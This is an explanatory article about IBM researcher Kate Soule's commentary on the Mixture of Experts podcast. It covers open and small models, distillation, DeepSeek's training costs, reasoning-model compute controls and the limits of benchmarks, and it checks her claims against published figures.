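# Kate Soule's commentary on IBM's Mixture of Experts podcast

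## Kate Soule, the podcast and the terms of the discussion

Kate Soule directs technical product management for Granite, IBM's family of language models. She has also been a regular panelist on *Mixture of Experts*, IBM's weekly podcast about AI news, since May 2024, the month it began. Her commentary covers OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and many smaller stories, often within days of the event. She most often discusses open and small models, reasoning models and the benchmarks used to rank them, and the safety of AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

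### From consulting to Granite

Soule came to AI from the business side. An undated biography, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Kate Soule*, lists a statistics degree from Cornell, work as a senior consultant in Deloitte's AI practice, and an MBA from MIT Sloan, where she studied how to explain machine learning results to people without technical training. In an older profile, IBM Research describes her as a senior manager in charge of business strategy for its Exploratory AI team, which included the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Her team looked for commercial uses for experimental work and ran the membership programme through which outside partners helped fund the lab's research. The profile also lists a 2023 conference paper on routing, the problem of using benchmark results to choose which of several language models should handle a query.

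Soule later became Director of Technical Product Management for Granite. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm that follows software developers, interviewed her in that role at IBM's TechXchange conference in October 2025, in a video that IBM sponsored. IBM Research's undated staff list, *People*, gives her the same title. No dated source from 2026 confirms that she still held the post late that year, and none reports a move.

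Soule knows from her work at IBM how the company builds Granite and what its business clients ask for. She is an informed outsider on the inner workings of new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and relies on the same announcements and papers as everyone else.

### The show and its panel

IBM published the first episode of *Mixture of Experts* on 3 May 2024. New episodes come out on Fridays, according to IBM's *Podcasts*, and most run for between 30 and 50 minutes. IBM promises on the podcast's official page to separate "the AI news from the AI noise". The host puts three or four stories to a panel of two or three people, who respond with little time to prepare. The title is a pun on the mixture-of-experts model, a type of neural network.

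Tim Hwang hosted the show from the start, with Bryan Casey standing in for some episodes. David Zax joined as co-host in September 2026, and the 2 October description of IBM's *Mixture of Experts* calls him the new full-time host. Most panelists work for IBM, but outsiders occasionally take part. Anastasia Stasenko, chief executive of the AI company pleias, joined an episode that Hwang recorded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

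Every episode carries a disclaimer. In the one for Soule's first appearance, IBM states that the opinions are solely those of the participants and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Her comments therefore do not commit IBM, though she is an IBM employee discussing the market in which IBM sells.

Four colleagues recur in the discussions around her:

- **Chris Hay** sat on the first panel and has shared eight episodes with Soule, more than anyone else. IBM often books him for episodes on coding tools.
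- **Kush Varshney**, an IBM Fellow, was also on the first panel, and joined Soule for the episodes on Granite 3.0 and Granite 4.0. (Shobhit Varshney, another regular, is a different person.)
- **Kaoutar El Maghraoui** is the panel's usual voice on chips and computing hardware, and gave the hardware review in the show's look back at 2025.
- **Gabe Goodhart** made the case for open source in that same review. A personal wiki page, *Tim Hwang*, gives his title as Chief Architect, AI Open Innovation, but it is a weak source: it dates a December 2025 panel to April 2026.

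### Granite and IBM's interest in it

Granite is IBM's line of comparatively small models for businesses. The weights are open, so anyone can download the trained models, and RedMonk notes that IBM releases them under the Apache 2 licence, which lets companies use and modify them commercially for free. IBM released Granite 3.0 in October 2024, Granite 3.2 in February 2025, Granite 4.0 in October 2025 and Granite 4.2 in September 2026. Granite 4.2 comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that the show discussed in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the largest Granite 4.2 model.

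Granite 4.0's small size is a commercial choice. IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* contrasts it with rivals' trillion-parameter models and describes a design that cuts memory demands by over 70%. The article also promotes the Granite family's certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly, as a reason for cautious businesses to trust an open model.

If the weights are free, IBM has to earn its money elsewhere. The podcast's web page advertises watsonx Orchestrate, IBM software for building assistants and agents, along with the company's AI expertise and services. A business that decides it can run a small open model is presumably a better prospect for those products than one that sends everything to OpenAI, so Soule's preference for small models also serves IBM's commercial interests.

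The overlap is sometimes direct. In October 2024 Soule sat on a panel that, according to IBM, explained how the team created the Granite 3.0 models, and she returned for the launches of 3.2 and 4.0. In December 2025 the panel discussed Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. In its description of the episode, IBM laments that most labs had become less transparent, then points out that Granite scored 95 out of 100. Soule had explained the same index on her first appearance, in May 2024.

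IBM also has ties to companies that Soule assesses. It announced a partnership with Anthropic in early October 2025, and three weeks later Soule was on the panel that discussed Anthropic's billion-dollar deal for Google's chips.

Her employer's interest does not make her wrong, but it matters most when outsiders can check little of what she says, such as when she reports what large companies want from AI. It matters much less when she describes a published model that anyone can download and test. The other panelists are free to disagree with her, but nearly all of them also work for IBM, so their agreement is not independent support.

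### Her episodes

Soule appeared on 26 panels of IBM's *Mixture of Experts*, ten in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, according to the episode descriptions. The table lists those most relevant to her recurring positions. The exact dates up to March 2025 come from IBM's page, and those for the autumn and winter of 2025 come from the podcast's Metacast listing.

| Episode | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
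| 4 | 24 May 2024 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM's Think conference |
| 26 | 25 October 2024 | Granite 3.0, NVIDIA's Nemotron |
| 29 | 15 November 2024 | Limits of scaling, agents, artificial general intelligence |
| 36 | 3 January 2025 | OpenAI o3, DeepSeek-V3, the Brundage–Marcus bet on AI progress |
| 40 | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek facts and hype, distillation |
| 44 | 27 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Granite 3.2, emergent misalignment |
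| Bonus | Shortly after episode 44 | GPT-4.5 and the future of pre-training |
| 48 | 28 March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5, image generation |
| 65 | July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think at the mathematics olympiad, ChatGPT agent, US AI Action Plan |
| 75 | 3 October 2025 | Granite 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sora 2 |
| 79 | 31 October 2025 | Anthropic's deal for Google's TPU chips, insuring AI risk |
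| 85 | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, transparency index, Amazon's Nova models |

Her other appearances are in episodes 5, 8, 14, 16, 19, 20 and 33 in 2024, and 43, 50, 52, 54, 57, 63 and 72 in 2025. This list could be missing episode 35 or 77, because IBM did not name a panel in either description.

Soule's last appearance found is in episode 85. She is not on the panels from then until 3 April 2026, or in the five episodes from 18 September to 16 October 2026. Abraham Daniels presented Granite 4.2 when the show covered it that September. Most of the spring and summer of 2026 is unaccounted for, and her absence from the other panels is not evidence that she has left the podcast or IBM.

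### How far to trust the transcripts

IBM publishes transcripts with the episodes on its site, and they are the main written record of what Soule has said. They contain errors. In the episode 44 transcript, at least one line under her name is plainly Hwang's, and in the episode 36 transcript, a sum in the millions appears as "USD 5,000". Misattribution is the more serious error, because a host often voices a view he does not hold to start an argument, and readers may then take that view for a panelist's opinion.

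The text is also edited. The transcript in IBM's *Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 vibe check and Google's data center investments* opens with a joking exchange between Hay and Hwang as a teaser before the introduction, and includes a stage direction in square brackets. IBM's surrounding pages also contain mistakes. The official episode list repeats the subjects of episode 44 under episode 46, which was about the Chinese agent Manus, vibe coding and scaling laws.

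By autumn 2026 IBM had added a sentence to the standard disclaimer saying that it may use AI tools to transcribe episodes and that its production team reviews the result. The descriptions from Soule's period lack this sentence, so it does not explain the earlier errors. Anyone quoting a doubtful passage should check it against the recording or a second transcript, especially when the point depends on a figure or on who is speaking.

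### The terms, along the path of one model

The panelists use many technical terms and rarely define them. Most of these terms can be explained in order, from a model's first training run to its use by a customer. Suppose a developer builds a language model and an insurance company later uses it to handle claims.

The developer begins with **pre-training**, the largest training stage. The model reads an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and predicts each next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one hundredth. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty.

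How much computation this takes depends partly on the model's design. In a conventional "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. A **mixture-of-experts model** has many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek V4 is an extreme case. IBM puts its activation rate at 3%, so about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are used for any one token. The model therefore needs far less computation than its size suggests, but whoever runs it must still store all 1.6 trillion parameters.

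A pre-trained model continues text, but it is not yet much use to an insurer. In **fine-tuning**, the developer or the insurer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as claim letters paired with good replies, to change how it behaves. In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying an example reply, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a claim, the score might depend on whether the model worked out the right payment.

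Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce a **reasoning model**, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. These steps cost money each time someone asks a question. A model that writes 4,000 tokens of working before a 200-token reply generates twenty-one times as many tokens as the reply alone requires. The computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called **inference-time compute**. The insurer can pay for long working on a disputed claim and skip it on a routine one, which was not possible with earlier models.

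The large model may still be too expensive for millions of routine letters. The developer can reduce the cost through **distillation**, which means training another model, usually a smaller one, on the large model's outputs. The small model learns part of the large one's skill and costs much less to run. A competitor can also distill a model it does not own if it can collect enough outputs, which is why the technique causes disputes between companies.

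Next the developer decides how to release the result. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and charge for access, or publish them as an **open-weight model** that anyone can download. Panelists on the show often call such a model "open source". Strictly, open source requires more, including the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the system. Even with only the weights, the insurer can run the model on its own machines, keep customers' letters in-house and fine-tune the model again.

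Finally, the insurer uses the model. If the model only drafts replies for an employee to read, a mistake wastes a little time. The insurer may instead set it up as an **agent**, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agent opens the claim file, looks up the policy, checks a repair price in a browser and issues the payment. A mistake at the second step can carry through to the last before anyone looks. Many companies add a **guardrail model**, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. IBM's guardrail model is called Granite Guardian.

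## Open models, small models and DeepSeek

Soule's main argument about the AI market is that large models are worth building chiefly because they can teach small ones. She made it most fully in episode 40, at the end of January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. NVIDIA's share price had just fallen on the theory that AI would need fewer chips. Hwang opened IBM's *DeepSeek facts vs. hype, model distillation and open-source competition* by asking the panel to rate how big a deal R1 was, from 0 to 10. Soule gave it a 5 and Aaron Baughman, an IBM Fellow, a 7.5. Chris Hay answered "9.11 or 9.9", a joke about language models that cannot tell which number is larger.

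Later in the episode Hwang asked whether distillation removes the reason to invest in giant models. Soule replied that the incentive was "to build really big models to help you build really small models", not to run the big ones at inference time. She said Meta and DeepSeek were already releasing very large models openly, and anyone could use the outputs to train smaller ones at little cost. She argued that businesses would have no reason to pay for a large closed model when they could customise an open one. She expected small models eventually to run "80 percent to 90 percent" of generative AI workflows, but did not say when or give a source for the figure.

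Her one exception was labs pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. She said these labs would have to keep training the biggest models they could, and would keep them closed.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

Many news reports that month put the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at about $5.5 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek counted the hours its NVIDIA H800 chips spent on the final training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

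| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek notes that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also covers no salaries.

Hwang mentioned that Soule had been angry in the show's Slack channel about the coverage. On air she accepted the number but disputed the conclusion people drew from it. Treating it as the cost of a model, she said, is like assuming that someone who runs a marathon will only ever run 26 miles, when the runner has trained for months beforehand. She also compared it to a runner who naps between miles and counts only the time spent running. The training miles are a good comparison, since DeepSeek itself leaves the equivalent preparation out of its number. The naps fit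 less well, because the pre-training hours come to about 54 days of continuous work on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek reports finishing in under two months without ever having to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Soule also thought the true cost was probably "orders of magnitude higher". Two orders of magnitude would mean more than $500 million. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 do not give its research spending, so her estimate remains an informed guess.

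The narrow figure holds up. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate from V3's size and data that training took about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times the hours DeepSeek reported. Llama, a dense model, also has eleven times as many active parameters, 405 billion to V3's 37 billion. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could explain most of the difference in hours. Soule had already singled out that design when the panel first discussed V3, in IBM's *OpenAI o3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Brundage/Marcus AI bet* (2025).

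She raised another hidden cost in the same discussion, suspecting that V3 had learned from text that other companies had paid to generate with their own large models. DeepSeek later partly confirmed this in a revised version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately including OpenAI's output in the final phase of pre-training.

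The revised paper also reports that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same rental rate. That is about 5% of V3's total and again excludes preliminary experiments. The low cost supports a point that Hay made in episode 40 and Soule took up, that improving a strong base model is comparatively cheap once someone else has paid for it and released it.

### How R1 taught smaller models

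DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without any worked answers to imitate. For each maths, coding or logic question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers and the format. Training then scored each attempt against the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

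Suppose four of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to produce text like the correct attempts. If all 16 fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. Hay compared the process to monkeys at typewriters, because a model that rarely succeeds takes a long time to learn this way.

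V3 was strong enough to succeed fairly often. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, but 83.3% on a test of following format instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%. These scores support Soule's reading in episode 40 that reinforcement learning alone had gone remarkably far, and that models would still need some example data for tasks such as following instructions and using tools.

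DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six open Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Soule pointed out that distillation was nothing new, and gave the example of Vicuna, which she said students had distilled from Meta's first Llama. (Llama was in fact the student: Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.)

The best test of her thesis is DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained one copy for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no teacher, and distilled R1 into another. The scores below are percentages. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

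| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

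Distillation beat reinforcement learning alone on every test, and brought a model about one-twentieth of R1's size within about seven points of R1 on AIME. This strongly supports the claim that large models make good teachers. But Soule overstated the contrast when she said that reinforcement learning alone had failed to get "any real reasoning capabilities" out of Qwen-32B. The model trained that way matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Qwen's developers had released.

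DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company concludes that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation passes on an ability that a large model already has, so someone has to train that model first.

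Simple tasks, though, may not require a large teacher model. Hay said he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on his laptop, and that it did basic arithmetic as well as GPT-4o. An ordinary program worked out the steps, and he used a language model only to put them into words.

### What a distilled model gives up

Soule pointed out a drawback of distillation. The distilled versions of Llama and Qwen ranked well below the original models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which mostly tests things other than reasoning. The models had become better at reasoning but worse at much else. DeepSeek's paper doesn't show how large the loss is, because it reports the distilled models' results only on maths, science and coding. The gains are uneven even in those subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model easily beat GPT-4o at maths but lost to it at science. It also did better than GPT-4o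 on Codeforces programming contest problems but worse on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark.

She concluded that businesses would run "armies" of small models, each fitted to a particular task. That answers the objection about lost general ability, but it adds work. For every task, someone has to collect examples, check that fine-tuning has not damaged other abilities the model needs, and repeat the process when a better base model appears. Hay warned in the same conversation that this makes fine-tuning hard. A company with a few high-volume tasks can spread that effort over millions of requests, while one with hundreds of rare tasks may find it cheaper to pay for a large general model.

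### Open against closed

Soule works on an open model but does not argue that open models are inherently better. When Hwang asked in episode 36 whether they had any particular advantage in ability, she said she did not see it as a question of open versus closed. In her view, each model has its own strengths, and a company that buys only from one closed provider can't pick the best model for each task.

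The licence matters more to her argument. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including training other models. Soule said this eroded the advantage that closed labs had gained by keeping their biggest models to themselves. When Hwang brought up the accusation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, she replied that people had been training on GPT outputs for years, probably often without the right to, and that it "almost doesn't matter anymore" because R1 was now available. That is true of what developers can do in practice, but the legal position is less clear, since DeepSeek's licence covers only DeepSeek's own rights and does not resolve any complaint OpenAI might have.

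The panel returned to the subject two months later, in IBM's *DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini Canvas and GPT-4o image generation*. Hwang asked whether the top model in the world in 2026 would be open source. Soule rejected the idea of a single top model and said the best one is whichever performs best on the user's task at a given cost. Kush Varshney said open was "gonna dominate into 2026", though he later explained that he meant open culture more than any particular model. Skyler Speakman, a research scientist at IBM, predicted open models would be the most used and suggested Hugging Face downloads as a rough measure.

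Soule objected that this measure would favour small models, because few developers can download and run a model as large as DeepSeek's. The whole model has to be held in memory, so DeepSeek's own instructions for running R1 are written for 16 H800 chips. She expected people to use large open models mostly through hosting services, and to use small ones more in 2025 and 2026.

She also named a weakness of open models that lies mostly outside the models themselves. OpenAI had just released an image generator that worked far more closely with its language model than earlier versions did. Soule attributed the improvement largely to the design of the surrounding system, and said that OpenAI coordinated its models with a layer of software it had never released. Open-model developers lack both that software and the revenue to pay for it. This qualifies her January argument, because a business that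 downloads an open model of similar ability still does not get everything a closed lab sells.

### Transparency and Granite 4.0

A company can learn little from a model's published weights about how the developer made it. In episode 4, Soule explained one attempt to measure developers' openness about this, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a set of 100 questions for developers in three areas. The questions about the stages before training cover where the data came from and the developer's rights to it. Others cover whether the developer has tested the model for risks and described them, and how it enforces its rules on use. Learning Library's *Voice Rights, Transparency Index, Watsonx* reproduces the episode's captions.

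IBM scored 64 out of 100 in that May 2024 edition and 95 in December 2025. Stanford revised the questions in between, so the rise does not measure IBM's improvement alone. DeepSeek shows why the index covers more than weights. It published V3's weights and many of its training methods, but only a general description of the training data, which doesn't tell a company whose text went into the model.

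In October 2025 Soule presented Granite 4.0 in episode 75, which Learning Library's *Granite 4, Sora 2, OpenAI E‑Commerce* also transcribes. She said each model would fit on a single GPU, even a cheaper one, whereas other models might need eight H100s. The smallest took about 4 gigabytes of memory even with a text of 128,000 tokens, and outperformed the largest Granite 3 model. Granite 4.0 saves memory by using a hybrid architecture. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer stores information about every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Granite 4.0 replaces many of those layers with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size.

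Soule did not name the tests on which the small model won, and she was describing her own product. Still, the release illustrates her argument that good small models can take over work from larger ones. She also said that IBM would scale the design both up and down, so she did not think the smallest model would always be enough.

Varshney added that IBM had begun signing the models cryptographically so that outsiders could verify them. He described IBM's openness about how it developed Granite as part of a trend in which IBM was ahead. IBM did score well in the December index, but most other developers had become less transparent, so the index did not support his claim of a trend.

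### The thesis by late 2026

Strong open teacher models have kept appearing, as Soule expected. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The answer to Hwang's question about 2026 is therefore no, but a business that can wait a few months can get similar ability from a model whose weights it can download and adapt.

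The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The congressional report covered in the article names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and calls the trend a security risk. The companies' reasons are close to those Soule gave in January 2025.

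OpenAI released its own open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the larger one has 120 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion of them for each token and took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. That would cost $4.2 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for H800s, though H100s are better chips. Soule had predicted that R1 would not change the big American labs' strategy and that they would not open their most advanced work. OpenAI's release fits her prediction, because the company opened a model that is cheap to run and kept its strongest ones closed.

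Distillation has become a bigger political problem than Soule suggested. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, much as Soule had. One US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. If the official is right, the open teacher models Soule relies on depend partly on closed labs continuing to build large models and sell access to them.

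Those sales are the strongest evidence against her claim that there is no incentive to build big models in order to run them. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Both companies also sell smaller models, so not all of that revenue comes from the largest ones. But customers will clearly pay enough for closed models to make them worth building and running, even with open alternatives a few months behind.

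Her forecast about workflows could still be right. No 2026 figures found break down business use by model size, so it can't be checked directly, and revenue is a poor substitute. If a company sends 85 of every 100 tasks to a small model at one cent each and the other 15 to a large model at a dollar each, about 95% of its spending goes to the large model, even though the small model handles most of the tasks.

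## Reasoning models, benchmarks and the pace of progress

Soule preferred small models and had doubts about ever larger ones. In episode 29, in November 2024, Hwang asked whether a million-GPU cluster would open within three years, and Soule answered, "No, I really don't think so." IBM's *Scaling AI, agent-led future and race to AGI* (2024) names the panel but has no transcript. Learning Library's *Will Million‑GPU Clusters Arrive?* reproduces the captions without speaker names, so readers must identify her turns from context, mostly from Hwang calling on her.

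### Scaling and AGI

Soule said progress had so far come from taking all the available data, adding all the available compute and training for as long as developers could afford. She thought this approach was weakening because "we're just running out of data". Naveen Rao, vice president of AI at the software company Databricks, said scaling had already broken, since nobody had shown a model bigger than GPT-4. Soule took the milder view that increasing size alone had reached its limit at the top end "to some degree", but that developers could still make small models more capable and use more compute on each answer. She said a single request might eventually cost ten times as much if the better answer was worth it.

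Soule was right about compute per answer and too pessimistic about training. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists pre-training, reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and the software around agents as the four drivers of progress, and finds that all four have kept working. Soule's forecast about the million-GPU cluster runs until November 2027.

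Discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), Soule said that better reasoning about cause and effect was useful and that some specialised models already did it in drug discovery. But she said a sentient system with a will of its own was "really more around marketing", and she doubted that anyone had an economic reason to build one. Hwang objected that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had been writing about powerful AI since graduate school. The other panelists agreed that the labs were sincere, though Rao put the chance of AI that truly reasons about causes within ten years at only 30%.

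Her distinction leaves out AGI in the sense labs mostly use, which doesn't require sentience and which they have an obvious commercial reason to build. Someone then says that "three to ten plus years" is more realistic, but the captions don't identify the speaker, so it isn't safe to quote this as her forecast.

### From training to thinking time

OpenAI announced o3 a month later, and the panel discussed it in episode 36. Soule described o3 as a shift in spending from training to inference-time compute. In IBM's transcript, she says the model searches through many possible solutions and picks the best, which means a longer wait.

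The benefit is easiest to see when a program can check the answers. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten attempts also cost ten times as much as one. Hay compared o3's benchmark results to "monkeys and typewriters" for this reason, although he was delighted with its predecessor o1 Pro for coding. Without an automatic check, the system also has to select the right attempt, so extra attempts help less.

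Soule's account underplays training. A model has to learn to use a long chain of reasoning well, as R1 did through reinforcement learning, so labs were mostly adding a new expense rather than replacing the expense of training.

She predicted that users would soon "set their compute budget" and time limit, so that one model could answer immediately, think for a minute or think for five, depending on the question. She expected "a lot more of that in 2025".

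OpenAI had already let developers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort for o1 in December 2024. In February 2025, less than two months after Soule's forecast, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a finer setting for how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. In IBM's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BeeAI agents, Granite 3.2 and emergent misalignment*, Soule called this a pragmatic approach that would "quickly become the norm", and said reasoning should be "a knob we can selectively apply". IBM released Granite 3.2 the same week with only an on/off switch for reasoning, but she said her team wanted to move to finer control.

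Developers build these controls in several ways. An on/off switch can be as simple as an instruction that the software adds to the prompt, if the developer has trained the model to respond to it. A token budget limits the length of the reasoning, and a model that reaches the limit has to answer based on its reasoning so far. An effort setting such as low, medium or high has no fixed limit. The developer trains the model to write more or less reasoning depending on the setting, and the model can still be brief on an easy question. Some products make the choice automatically. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Soule had imagined people choosing a number of minutes, but most of these controls use tokens or levels, and the wait also depends on server speed.

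In episode 36, Hwang asked whether a user might assign 10% of a model's thinking time to safety and 90% to the problem. Soule did not expect OpenAI to let users choose how a model spent its thinking, or to hand over "the keys to the kingdom". OpenAI's effort setting doesn't contradict her, because it controls the amount of reasoning and not how much of it goes to safety.

By episode 48, in March 2025, she was more interested in whether a model could stop on its own when it had written enough. She tested new reasoning models by asking "What is two plus two?" and seeing how much they wrote. According to IBM's transcript, R1 produced about five paragraphs, counting two fingers on one hand and two on the other, then toes. Google's Gemini 2.5 gave a short, correct answer. It also did better on her other question, "Where is Rome?"

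Needless reasoning is expensive at scale because, at $10 per million tokens, 500 extra tokens cost half a cent, or $5,000 a day for a service that answers a million easy questions daily. But two questions tried by hand are weak evidence, as Soule said herself. The visible reply can also understate how much a model reasoned, because some products hide part of the reasoning or show only a summary. A proper version of her test would count every token the model generated and include hard questions, to check that a model that reasons briefly doesn't also give up too early.

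### What a leaderboard can decide

The same episode opened with headlines calling a new version of DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the world, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Soule pointed out that the claim applied only to models without reasoning. She said the models differed by "like 0.01%", and that such a small gain on one benchmark would make no meaningful difference to a real task. In her view, a company can use a leaderboard to list models to start testing, then choose among them based on its own experiments on performance and cost.

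The 0.01% is a figure of speech, since one extra correct answer on a 500-question test adds 0.2 points. Statistics support her point, though. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. On the AIME, which has 30 questions a year, the standard error at the same score is about seven points.

Hay had said more bluntly in episode 36 that "benchmarks are stupid". He judged models by how well they coded for him, and switched to the slower o1 Pro when o1 couldn't handle a job. His method was the same as Soule's, except that he didn't use a shortlist.

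Her claim that small gaps don't matter is weaker for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 67%. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, had raised this compounding of errors in episode 29. A company that tests the whole task will notice the difference, so the objection doesn't affect her advice to test.

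The larger problem is that test results go out of date quickly. FrontierMath is a set of maths problems that can take specialists hours or days, and models solved under 2% of them when it came out in November 2024. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 a month later. Todd puts the best score at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In August 2025 he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most. A company that tested models on hard quantitative work in 2025 and ruled them out would have needed to test again within months, and it could have learned this from the FrontierMath scores.

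Skyler Speakman made a version of this point in episode 48. He cared less about DeepSeek's lead over its rivals than about how far its score had moved between January and March. Soule agreed that the momentum was exciting, and she accepted benchmarks as a fair way for labs to show progress towards AGI. Her argument works well for choosing between current models but is little help in predicting what next year's will be able to do, which matters more to a company planning a product or deciding whom to hire.

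### Pokémon as a test

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported standard benchmark results and how far the model got in a Pokémon game. Hwang asked the episode 44 panel whether the Pokémon result was useful or a gimmick.

Soule was unimpressed, and recalled the stream on the video site Twitch in which thousands of viewers submitted moves at once and still got through the game. If "a random number generator was able to play Pokémon successfully", she said, the result deserved little weight. Kaoutar El Maghraoui disagreed. She argued that a player has to understand the rules, anticipate an opponent and keep adapting, while standard benchmarks such as MMLU test knowledge rather than real-time decisions. Maya Murad, an IBM product manager, took a position between them. She said that games give clean results, but that agents now have to work in messy settings that are harder to turn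 into a test.

The viewers' inputs weren't truly random. People argued about strategy, and for part of the run the stream chose moves by vote. They also needed 16 days. Soule's objection is strong if a player passes by finishing eventually, but much weaker if the score depends on the number of moves, or on how far the player gets in a fixed number. Anthropic's comparison of its models supports El Maghraoui. It reported that an earlier Claude model failed to leave the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders. Soule did grant that games have clear rewards, which makes them well suited to training models with reinforcement learning.

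### The Brundage–Marcus bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet that tried to define AGI by a list of ten tasks. Marcus is a long-standing critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

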